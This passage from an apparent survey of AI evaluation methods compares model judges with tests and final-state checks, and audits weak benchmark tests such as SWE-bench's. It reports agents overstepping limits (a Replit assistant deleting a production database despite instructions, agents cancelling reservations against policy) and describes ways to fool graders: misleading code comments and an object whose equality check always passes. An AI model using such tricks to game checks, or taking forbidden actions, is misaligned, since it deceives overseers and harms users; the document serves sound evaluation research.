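The same feedback made the models worse at spotting contradictions. The smaller test set has 23 contradictory bundles, and Claude Haiku identified the contradiction in 12 fewer of them, a drop of 52 percentage points. Qwen identified four fewer and Gemini three fewer, though Gemini's drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a list of differences pushes the model to make the figures agree, when it should report that the documents can't be reconciled. A company that gives a model this kind of feedback should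 therefore check the documents for contradictions first.

These results depend on the ledger's answers being right, so finance professionals reviewed some of those answers. Two reviewers from American investment banks examined 75 bundles, including 25 that they both reviewed. They agreed on whether each shared bundle was acceptable, but sometimes differed on whether it needed minor fixes. A certified accountant then reviewed all 143 bundles in the smaller set, rejecting none and asking for minor fixes to seven. The accountant also confirmed that all 23 contradictions were real.

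The reviewers saw the expected entries and balance sheets before judging them. This is a weaker check than having them solve the bundles independently, because it is easier to miss an error in an answer that already looks complete. The documents are also clean, artificial text with the accounting policy fixed in advance, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle faded receipts, missing pages or a disagreement about policy.

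### Finding a reference outside the model's work

Real accounts don't come with a program that computes the right answer. The model's own calculation is the easiest thing to check, but checking it may catch very few errors. Guan and colleagues used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by the earliest cause of the mistake. Only two were errors in arithmetic or basic accounting relationships. In 145 cases the agent used wrong, missing or unsupported evidence, and in 32 it used the wrong definition, method or interpretation. Nobody checked the labels, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but arithmetic would probably still be a small part of the total.

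In one of these cases, an agent had to say how important a particular division was to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. It calculated the division's revenue as a share of the whole company's revenue and got 19.1%. It should have used the combined revenue of the divisions that Caterpillar reports separately, which gives 17.5%. The agent had found both totals but chose the wrong one. A checker that only repeated the calculation would also get 19.1% and miss the error.

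Answers about large public companies can often be checked against an outside reference. American companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission in a format that labels each number and states which items add up to which totals. Guan and colleagues tested their framework on 600 model answers to questions about these totals, including 96 wrong numerical answers. The framework compared the answers with the filings and rejected 94 of the 96, accepted one and gave no verdict on the other. It also rejected 17 correct answers.

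The framework helped much less when it had only a short passage and a table, without the filings. On two such question sets, 89.0% and 92.1% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% and 90.9% for a procedure that accepted every answer. The questions also differed, so the missing filings may not explain the whole difference.

A language model still identifies the figures, reporting periods and formula that apply to each check, and fixed rules then decide whether to accept the answer. The rules discard any quotation that doesn't appear in the source, which stops the model from inventing evidence. But the model can assign a real figure to the wrong period, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often that affects the verdict.

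Some accounting tasks can't be checked by recomputing figures from a ledger. For Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, more than 40 accounting professionals wrote tasks with an average of 13.7 grading criteria each, which a model judge applies. Mercor reports that the judge agrees with expert graders 97% of the time. If that figure applies to single criteria and the errors are independent, the judge would match the experts on every criterion in only about two tasks out of three. This approach can cover more kinds of work than checking against a ledger, but it again depends on opinion.

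### Comparing the state an agent leaves behind

After an agent changes a flight booking, a final-state check compares the resulting database with a correct one. In tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, the evaluation software creates the correct database by carrying out a prepared list of actions on a fresh copy. The agent can take the steps in another order or use different words with the customer, as long as the records end up the same. Some customers also need information, such as the size of a refund, so the software looks for the required facts in the agent's messages.

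The same idea works for agents that operate software through a screen. Cristescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath built 226 tasks on simulated business applications, including imitations of Salesforce and SAP. After the agent finishes, a script inspects the state of the application, so the agent gets no credit for filling in a form that the application never saved.

A final-state check also has to look for changes that nobody asked for. Suppose a customer has three open orders, 17, 18 and 19, and asks an agent to cancel order 17. The agent sends the database a command to cancel the customer's orders but omits the order number, so all three are cancelled. A script that checks only whether order 17 is cancelled will pass the agent, but a comparison of the whole database with the expected final state will fail it, because orders 18 and 19 should still be open.

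AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, compares the apps' data before and after the agent's work. Its tests check that the agent made the expected changes and no unexpected ones. An agent can therefore solve a task in several ways, but it fails if it damages other records.

These checks matter because agents have caused this kind of damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The paper also points out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. An evaluator who already has copies of the database from before and after the task can record what changed as well as whether the agent passed.

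The comparison can't be completely literal, because two correct runs may create records with different timestamps or identification numbers. The checker has to ignore those fields. Free text is harder. If the checker ignores the notes on an order because their wording varies, the agent can write anything there without failing.

A task may also have more than one correct final state. If two flights cost the same and the customer has no preference, a checker whose expected database contains only one of them will wrongly reject the other. The designer can add a preference to the customer's instructions so that only one result is correct, or write a test that accepts either flight. Adding a preference makes scoring easier, but it removes some of the ambiguity that agents would face in real work.

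If the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is the same as the original, so an agent that does nothing will pass. Evaluators can measure how much this affects a benchmark by running an agent that never acts. Even a complete comparison covers only what the database stores, so it can miss a rule that the agent broke on the way to the right result.

### Proofs that a program can check

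Proof checkers such as Lean need no reference solution. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted assumptions. Any valid proof passes, however unusual, and an invalid one can pass only if the kernel has a bug. Evaluators still have to reject proofs that add convenient assumptions or use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, which the software accepts with a warning.

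The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is the unsolved claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two. Someone might formalize it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q greater than N such that q − p is at most 2". This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so a model could choose the same prime for both and prove the statement using only the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which has been known since antiquity. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the model would have made no progress on the conjecture. A mathematician therefore still has to read the formal statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

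## Why a persuasive wrong answer can sway a judge but not a test

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a comment changing a model judge's verdict on an incorrect program. The program is supposed to count the prime numbers up to 300. For each number it looks for a divisor, but it starts at 1, which divides every number, so it never finds a prime and prints 0 instead of 62. The judge first called the program incorrect, then called it correct when it included a comment saying that a code expert had generated it. A test that compares the printed number with 62 would fail both versions.

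The two methods differ in what the verdict depends on. Let x be the text that a model submits and B(x) its behaviour, meaning everything the program does when it runs in the test environment, including its outputs, the files it changes and the time it takes. A test suite returns

V(x) = g(B(x))

where g compares the behaviour with the expected results. If two texts behave in the same way, so that B(x) = B(x′), they must get the same verdict. A judge returns

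J(x) = h(x, c)

where c is everything else in the judge's prompt, such as the instructions and any rival answer. The judge may still give both texts the same verdict, and a perfect reader of code always would, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. Evaluators have to measure how much a judge's verdicts depend on wording.

The guarantee for tests covers only changes that don't affect the code's behaviour. Rewriting a comment or renaming a variable inside a function normally doesn't affect it, but renaming a function that the tests call makes them fail. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the verdict is right. A suite with only four-number lists still passes the faulty summing function, and an overly strict test fails a correct repair even when it comes with a good explanation that might rightly persuade a judge.

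Wording can influence a judge in at least five ways:

| What changes | Example | Why a test doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Functions that the program never calls | They don't change the output |
| Order | The correct program comes second instead of first | Each program runs separately |
| Stated authorship | A comment says that an expert wrote the code | Python ignores comments |
| Claimed confidence | A comment says "correct code" | Python ignores comments |
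| Agreement | The prompt says that most people prefer one answer | The expected result stays the same |

The last of these is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what you are shown or told regardless of the facts. In the code experiments described below, nobody had trained a model to please the judges, so the results show how judges err before anyone tries hard to fool them.

### Six harmless changes to 2,000 programs

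Moon and colleagues took programs submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems with one correct and one wrong program each, and removed all the comments. They then made six altered versions of every program. Four versions each had a different kind of comment, which called the author an expert, called the author a beginner, declared the code correct or described the wrong task. The fifth replaced the variable names with 24 random letters, and the sixth added a function that the program never used. They compiled the altered programs, and three of the researchers checked by hand that the misleading descriptions hadn't changed the code.

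The judges read the task and the program, reasoned about them in writing and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows error rates, in percent, calculated from two judges' results on the Python programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | GPT-4o: correct programs rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs rejected |
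|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 35.8 |
| "Correct code" | 49.0 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| Expert author | 39.2 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Random variable names | 44.6 | 12.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| Unused function | 32.8 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 39.3 |
| Beginner author | 29.0 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 46.8 |
| Wrong task description | 17.5 | 39.5 | 14.5 | 51.3 |

Half of the programs are correct, so an accurate evaluator would pass 50% of them. GPT-4o passes 61% of the unaltered programs, 71% with the words "correct code" and 39% with the wrong description, even though the programs behave identically in all three cases.

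These comments mostly changed how readily GPT-4o accepted a program, and had less effect on how well it told correct programs from wrong ones. The quantity 1 − f − r, which measures that ability, was 0.48 without a comment and 0.43 with either comment. If every model in a comparison added the same comment, their ranking might therefore stay the same. But if the only difference between two equally accurate models was that one declared its code correct, GPT-4o would score that model about ten points higher.

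The cues affected some judges more than others. Calling the author an expert hardly affected Claude, while random variable names made both judges more lenient. The "correct code" comment had its largest effects on open models, raising the share of wrong Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 16.5% to 41.9%. Larger models weren't reliably less susceptible. Misleading descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points across the five languages, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may be less affected by the same comments.

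Extra length had a clear effect on the judges only when there was a lot of it. A single unused function sometimes made them stricter and sometimes more lenient. When Moon and colleagues added eight such functions to each Python program, the average wrong program grew from 365 characters to 1,975, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53.4% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%. A human reviewer might well have found the extra functions suspicious.

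Asking a judge for its reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem. In the cases that Moon and colleagues examined, a judge given a wrong task description repeated it and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. With the "correct code" and expert comments, the judge's reasoning about the code was sound but its verdict was still wrong, so someone who read only the reasoning would have had little cause to distrust the judge.

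### Why writing tests first didn't cure the bias

Moon and colleagues also tried having the judge write tests before it assessed the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash first read the task description and produced at least three inputs with their expected outputs. It then received the program and these tests, and had to work out whether the program would pass without running them.

This made the judge less sensitive to the six changes, especially on wrong programs, where the average shift in accuracy fell from 8.4 points to 4.1. On correct programs it fell only from 5.2 to 4.2. The "correct code" comment still raised the share of wrong programs the judge accepted from 30.3% to 37.0%. The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs also dropped from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected 36.2% of the correct ones, up from 20.3%.

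For the program that counts primes, the judge might correctly write down 62 as the expected output, but it would then have to predict what the program prints. If the loop is commented as trying every divisor from 2 upwards, the judge may trust the comment and predict 62, but running the program would give 0. Writing tests helps the judge ask better questions about the code, but it still answers them by reading the code.

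In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in models that had to reason about what code does. They gave 17 models 1,279 questions and altered the code's structure or added misleading text. The models often relied on the text around the code as a shortcut instead of following the code.

Running Gemini's tests would have eliminated the bias, because Gemini wrote them from the task description without seeing the program. Comments in the program could not have changed the expected or actual outputs. Some expected outputs might still have been wrong, which could have made the verdicts inaccurate. But an evaluator could have checked a short list of inputs and outputs once and used it for every program.

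### Choosing between two answers

Judges often compare two answers instead of grading one, for example when an agent has written several possible repairs and must submit only one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 such pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The judges had to pick the better of two programs, two repairs or two unit tests. For the programs and repairs, Jiang and colleagues ran an existing test suite to determine which answer was correct, while the judges had to choose without running the code.

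Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge, averaging 82.1% across the three kinds of task, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 79.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 59.1%. Judges have improved, but the best one here still chose the wrong answer almost one time in five.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Jiang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picked the second answer would score exactly 50%. But averaging doesn't help someone who needs a verdict on a single pair. They could ask the judge in both orders and accept only matching verdicts, though that leaves some pairs undecided.

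Choosing correctly gets harder with more candidates. Jiang and colleagues also gave judges sets of five programs and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 42.5% of the time on its own. The mistakes in Gemini's programs may be harder to spot. But some judges did relatively better on one model's programs and others on another's, which suggests that coding style or formatting also played a part.

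When Jiang and colleagues deleted the comments from the code, the average accuracy of 12 judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. When they instead showed the judges the model's whole response, including the explanation around the code, accuracy rose to 71.4%. Comments and explanations evidently contain useful evidence as well as potential distractions. Deleting comments still looks like a reasonable precaution, since it lowered accuracy by only about one point and would remove four of the six changes that Moon and colleagues tested. It would not address variable names, unused functions or order.

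In the 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues), all the judges were unstable when the researchers changed the order of answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments. This included the reasoning models, despite their better average accuracy.

The same instability appears when the answers stay fixed and only the judge's prompt changes. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested 12 kinds of cue in the prompt, including claims of authority, remarks about length and irrelevant distractions. The GPT-based judge's accuracy fell most when it chose between unit tests, where a distraction reduced it from 77.5% to 62.5%.

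Cues that favoured one answer often raised a judge's accuracy when that answer was correct and lowered it when it was wrong. A judge will therefore look more capable than it is if the reference set happens to put the correct answer in the position the judge prefers. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how much such cues change a judge's verdicts alongside its accuracy.

A judge that approves every answer is stable but not useful. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library, therefore tests judges with two kinds of edits to answers. Some keep an answer's meaning and should not change its score, while others change the meaning and should change the score.

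### The polite cancellation

Reading can also mislead a judge when the answer is a conversation. In one episode that Im recorded on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent did so against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the episode, but the final-state check failed it because the reservation should still have been in the database.

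This kind of disagreement was common. Im ran each of 90 airline and retail tasks three times with every pairing of two agent models and four combinations of safeguards, which gave the 2,160 episodes mentioned earlier. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the final-state check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed. Assuming the final-state check was usually right, most of the judge's errors favored the agent.

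To test that assumption, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict or the benchmark's reference answers. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 episodes and settled the disagreements by discussion. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the final-state check agreed with their labels on whether the request was handled correctly 81.8% of the time. The judge agreed 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for answering "yes" every time.

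In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a change it should not have made at all. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, and still passed 10 when Im gave it complete transcripts instead of shortened ones. Im then tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, and gave both judges the policy document in a separate run. The table shows the results with complete transcripts. The 53 wrong decisions include the 11 forbidden changes and cases where the agent failed to make a required change or made the wrong one.

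| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Giving the weaker judge the policy document made almost no difference, so missing information can't fully explain its errors. The stronger judge caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. Its perfect catch rate therefore doesn't show that it could tell correct episodes from incorrect ones, since a judge that failed every episode would have the same rate.

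The two-fact rule uses no language model. It checks whether the task called for any change to the database and whether the agent made one, and fails the episode if the two differ. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it used the benchmark's reference answers to determine whether a change was called for, and the judges were not given those answers. Forbidden changes are easy to detect with that information. The result shows how valuable a small piece of reference information can be, and a company could supply it by recording in advance which types of request should lead to a change.

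The rule missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the agent had to change something but changed the wrong thing or did it at the wrong time. The rule would pass an agent that booked a flight to the wrong city. Even without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten more of the wrong decisions than the rule did, but it also rejected more correct work. Their overall rates of agreement with the human labels on whether the request was handled correctly were too close to separate.

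With only 11 cases, the exact failure rate is uncertain. A judge that caught one forbidden change in five would still miss 11 in a row about 9% of the time. The labels are less of a worry, because both annotators had independently objected to the agent's decision in 10 of the 11 cases. Forbidden changes weren't rare, since the agents made them in 58 of 300 airline episodes without safeguards.

Im didn't vary the wording of the conversations, so the study can't show that politeness caused the judge to pass the bad ones. A direct test would keep the agent's actions fixed and make its messages ruder or less confident.

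The safeguards do provide an example of a model's verdict depending on the text it receives. In one retail episode, a customer wanted to modify a pending order, which the policy allowed. A second model had to approve the change, but the software passed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. The model rejected the valid change five times, and the last four rejections cited the lack of confirmation in the conversation that the order was pending. The database contained the correct status throughout, so a program that checked the status there would have approved the change.

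### Where the immunity ends

Im's judge nearly always repeated its verdict, so asking it again would barely help. If a judge made independent mistakes on 20% of its calls, taking the majority of three calls would cut the error rate to about 10%. But a misleading comment that causes a mistake is present in every call, so the majority can be wrong as well. Tests also repeat their mistakes, since a test with a wrong expected value will fail the same correct program every time.

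Tests still depend on human judgment. Someone has to decide what a program should do, or whether an airline's policy allows a cancellation, and these decisions can be difficult. When Im and the second annotator judged whether agents had followed the policy, they agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after meeting to clarify the criteria. None of the automatic evaluators, including the final-state check, matched their final compliance labels better than simply labeling every episode "compliant" would have.

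People who write tests can make mistakes, but an answer can't persuade them if they finish the test before the answer exists. That protection weakens when someone revises a test after reading an answer that failed it, because the model's explanation may convince them to loosen a test that was right. Reviewers can reduce this risk by deciding what the task requires before they look at the failed answer.

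Using a language model to find the final answer in a longer response can also reintroduce a model judge. If the reference answer is 63 minutes and the response says "53 minutes, or 63 if you include the walk", a model given both may mark the response correct. The evaluator can instead have the model extract one answer without access to the reference, then use a program to compare the two. This prevents the model from choosing a number because it matches the reference, though the response's wording may still influence which number it treats as final.

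The argument also assumes that the submitted program can't change the checker, so that the comparison g in V(x) = g(B(x)) stays the same for every submission. If a Python program runs in the same process as its tests, it can return an object whose equality method always returns true. A test that checks whether the result equals 9 then passes regardless of what the program calculated. The false-accept rate for such programs could reach 100%, higher than for most of the judges above. Evaluators can prevent this by running the program in a separate process, converting its output to plain text or numbers, and comparing that output where the program has no access.

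## When the check is wrong: bad solutions accepted and good ones rejected

A checker can return the wrong verdict even when nobody tampers with it. The function below should return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

It passes the first three of these tests and fails the fourth:

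| List | Correct answer | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2, 9, 9, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| −4, −1, −6 | −1 | 0 |

The function starts from zero and looks for a larger number, so it never returns a negative number. A suite with only the first three tests would accept the function. Adding a hundred more lists of positive numbers wouldn't help, because the bug appears only when every number is negative.

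EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Liu, Xia and colleagues, generates extra tests for short exercises like this one. It alters existing inputs according to their type, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list, and gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. The expected outputs have to come from a reference solution, so a mistake in the reference becomes a mistake in the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checker errors, reports that wrong references affect 11% of HumanEval's solutions.

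### How many accepted patches are wrong

A new test for a bug fix in a large codebase has to go in the right file and import the right parts of the program. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose where each test should go and then write it. The researchers ran these tests on patches from agents on the public SWE-bench leaderboards. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

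One task came from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data, and the developer's test left gaps in both lists. One agent's patch passed the test by removing the gaps from each list separately. But if only x has a gap, the lists end up with different lengths and the patched function stops with an error.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests in 23 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents had produced 599 passing patches for the 23 Lite tasks, and 28.4% of these were wrong. Of the 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, 15.7% were wrong. The researchers counted only patches for tasks they already knew had weak tests, so these percentages aren't error rates for the benchmarks as a whole.

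Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches by three agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just those in the files that the developer had edited, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference patch, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently in some way.

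A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 certainly incorrect. In one case, a geometry function in SymPy reported imaginary coordinates when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch stopped the false report by switching off the check under the setting that caused the problem, which also let imaginary coordinates through. Wang and colleagues estimate from both parts of their study that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect.

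In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong patches more aggressively, in two stages. In the first, they find the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and a model writes tests for any that no test has run. In the second, a model writes mutants, which here are versions of the reference patch that contain a subtle fault but still pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the task and behaves differently from the reference patch, and another model then writes a test that rejects it.

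The mutants mattered much more than the coverage. The model's initial tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that none had run raised this to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. The toy function's first three tests already run every line, but running a line doesn't ensure that anything checks its result.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In one Django task, 25 patches passed the original test, which used only text passwords, but couldn't handle a database password stored as a number.

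Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran the UTBoost tests on the same 11,041 patches and rejected only 105, about 1%. *TestJack* (2026), which audits individual agent runs, rejected 61 of 805 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified, or 7.6%. Estimates for the same benchmark therefore range from 1% to 20%. Part of this variation comes from the agents, but the 1% and 20% figures describe the same patches, so the difference between those two must come from the added tests.

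Estimates of the share of accepted patches that are wrong can be too low, because searches miss some wrong patches, or too high, because some of the new tests are unfair. *TestJack* limits the second problem by requiring each new test to check something the prompt asks for and to accept the reference solution. For SWE-bench Verified, a share near 10% looks more plausible than either extreme, though nobody has settled the figure.

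Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. *TestJack* rejected 29.2% of passing runs on SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, whose tests people wrote from scratch for the benchmark. Programming contests seem to have better tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined accepted submissions to AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and found bugs in 589 of them, or 2.9% of the sample. A contest problem specifies its inputs and outputs exactly, which a bug report rarely does.

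Other audits count the tasks that have faulty checks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for wrong solutions that pass, and found them for 9 of 112 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 and for 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. One of the DeepSWE tasks asks for code that encodes and decodes data. A wrong solution that passed kept its index in memory, so it could decode the data only in the running process that had encoded it. A task counts here if even one wrong patch passes, so the result shows how often someone looking for such a patch would succeed, though ordinary agents may never write one.

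The software around the tests can also turn a failure into a pass. SWE-bench reads each test's result from a log, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that its log reader mishandled two-line entries, sometimes recording a test's description as its name and failing to track the real test. They found such labelling errors in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. After they repaired the reader and the labels, 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong. *VerifierBench* left out 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the software that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

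### Correct solutions that fail

A wrong patch that passes the tests is harder to notice than a correct patch that fails them, because the failure leaves an error message. OpenAI used such failures to choose what to audit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

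A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, illustrates the first kind of flaw. Users wanted its diagrams to show the types written in their code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test starts. SWE-bench's builders had tried to remove tasks that depend on invented names, and three reviewers had approved every task in the Verified set, but neither step removed this one.

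In a SymPy task, the tests covered more bugs than the task description did. The developer had fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request, but the description came from only one of the three bug reports. Models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure, which represents 82 tasks, doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed. If every task outside the audit were sound, 16.4% of the 500 would be flawed. The true share could be higher, but o3 solved the other tasks consistently, so their tests must accept at least one approach. A model without inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and models that do better may have seen the solutions in training.

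When it published this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. Two groups then reviewed those 286 separately:

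- Agents with access to each task's codebase ran tests and investigated why models had failed. They repeated this several times for each task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, tests and reference patch before looking at the automatic analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

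The flaws fell into four categories: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements the tests enforced, tests that covered too little of the requested feature, and prompts that pointed models toward the wrong behaviour. Tests that cover too little let incomplete work pass, while the other three flaws make correct work fail.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that covered too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (roughly 69) and the agents in 4.1% (roughly 30). The engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

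Even the engineers' figure for low coverage is probably too low. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and the filter relied partly on failed attempts. Failures can reveal that a test is too strict, but a lenient test is harder to catch this way because it counts wrong solutions as successes. *TestJack* started from successes instead, and its 29.2% rejection rate on SWE-bench Pro suggests that lenient tests are common there.

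Public complaints have a similar bias. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a revision that began with 119 tasks that people had reported as faulty. Its developers revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. People have much more reason to report a test that rejected their agent's work than one that wrongly accepted it.

A larger cleanup, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89, about two-thirds of the benchmark in total. Its definition of a defect was broader than OpenAI's and included instructions that give away part of the solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and could still pass 23 of them without a correct solution. The same kind of attack succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, so weak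 tests are avoidable.

### Answers, databases and web pages

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference tend to reject correct answers, unlike SWE-bench's weakest tests, which accept incorrect solutions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept just 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of their language, format or notation.

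The choice of checker can matter more than the type of answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms. In one group of 15,704 of these answers, one checker rejected 50.0% and another rejected 4.4%. A model that wrote its answers that way could therefore lose half its score under the first checker and hardly any under the second.

Checks can also accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a procedure that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. Allowing for rounding is useful for a measurement, but it makes no sense when the question asks how many ways some objects can be arranged.

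A checker can even reject every correct answer and accept a wrong one. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, give an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. The instructions ask for a ranked list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text. The checker searches the list for names such as "Foscarnet", so it fails models that follow the instructions and can pass models that write names instead. In another task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads another. Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in the benchmark by having language models compare its instructions, solutions and checkers, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Several rounds of human review had missed them, perhaps because the people who wrote the tasks already knew what they meant.

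Final-state checks can also be too lenient. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide for building agent benchmarks, points out that tau-bench can give credit for an empty response when a task requires no change to the database and lists no facts that the agent must mention. Checks can also be too lenient on tasks that do require work. *Veritas* (2026) audited 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which runs its tests on the final state, and found six whose tests accept a corrupted output.

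AppWorld's before-and-after comparison should catch unrequested changes, but it can miss repeated ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) repeated parts of correct solutions so that the agent made the same change twice. Of the five kinds of task tested in which the repetition altered the data, AppWorld's tests accepted the duplicates in two. A user would probably not consider a task successful if the assistant created the same record twice.

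Strict rules seem to be more of a problem for web agents. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 comparison of automatic evaluators with expert labels, found that the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks under-report how often agents succeed. This is consistent with Cristescu and colleagues' complaint that WebArena's text matching rejects valid answers. An address or product description can be written in many acceptable ways, and the rules usually cover only those their author thought of.

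### Checkers that models write

Writing good checkers takes expert time, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. *VerifierBench* measured how well this works. It gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks, and each model wrote a program for every task to decide whether a proposed solution was correct. The benchmark ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks.

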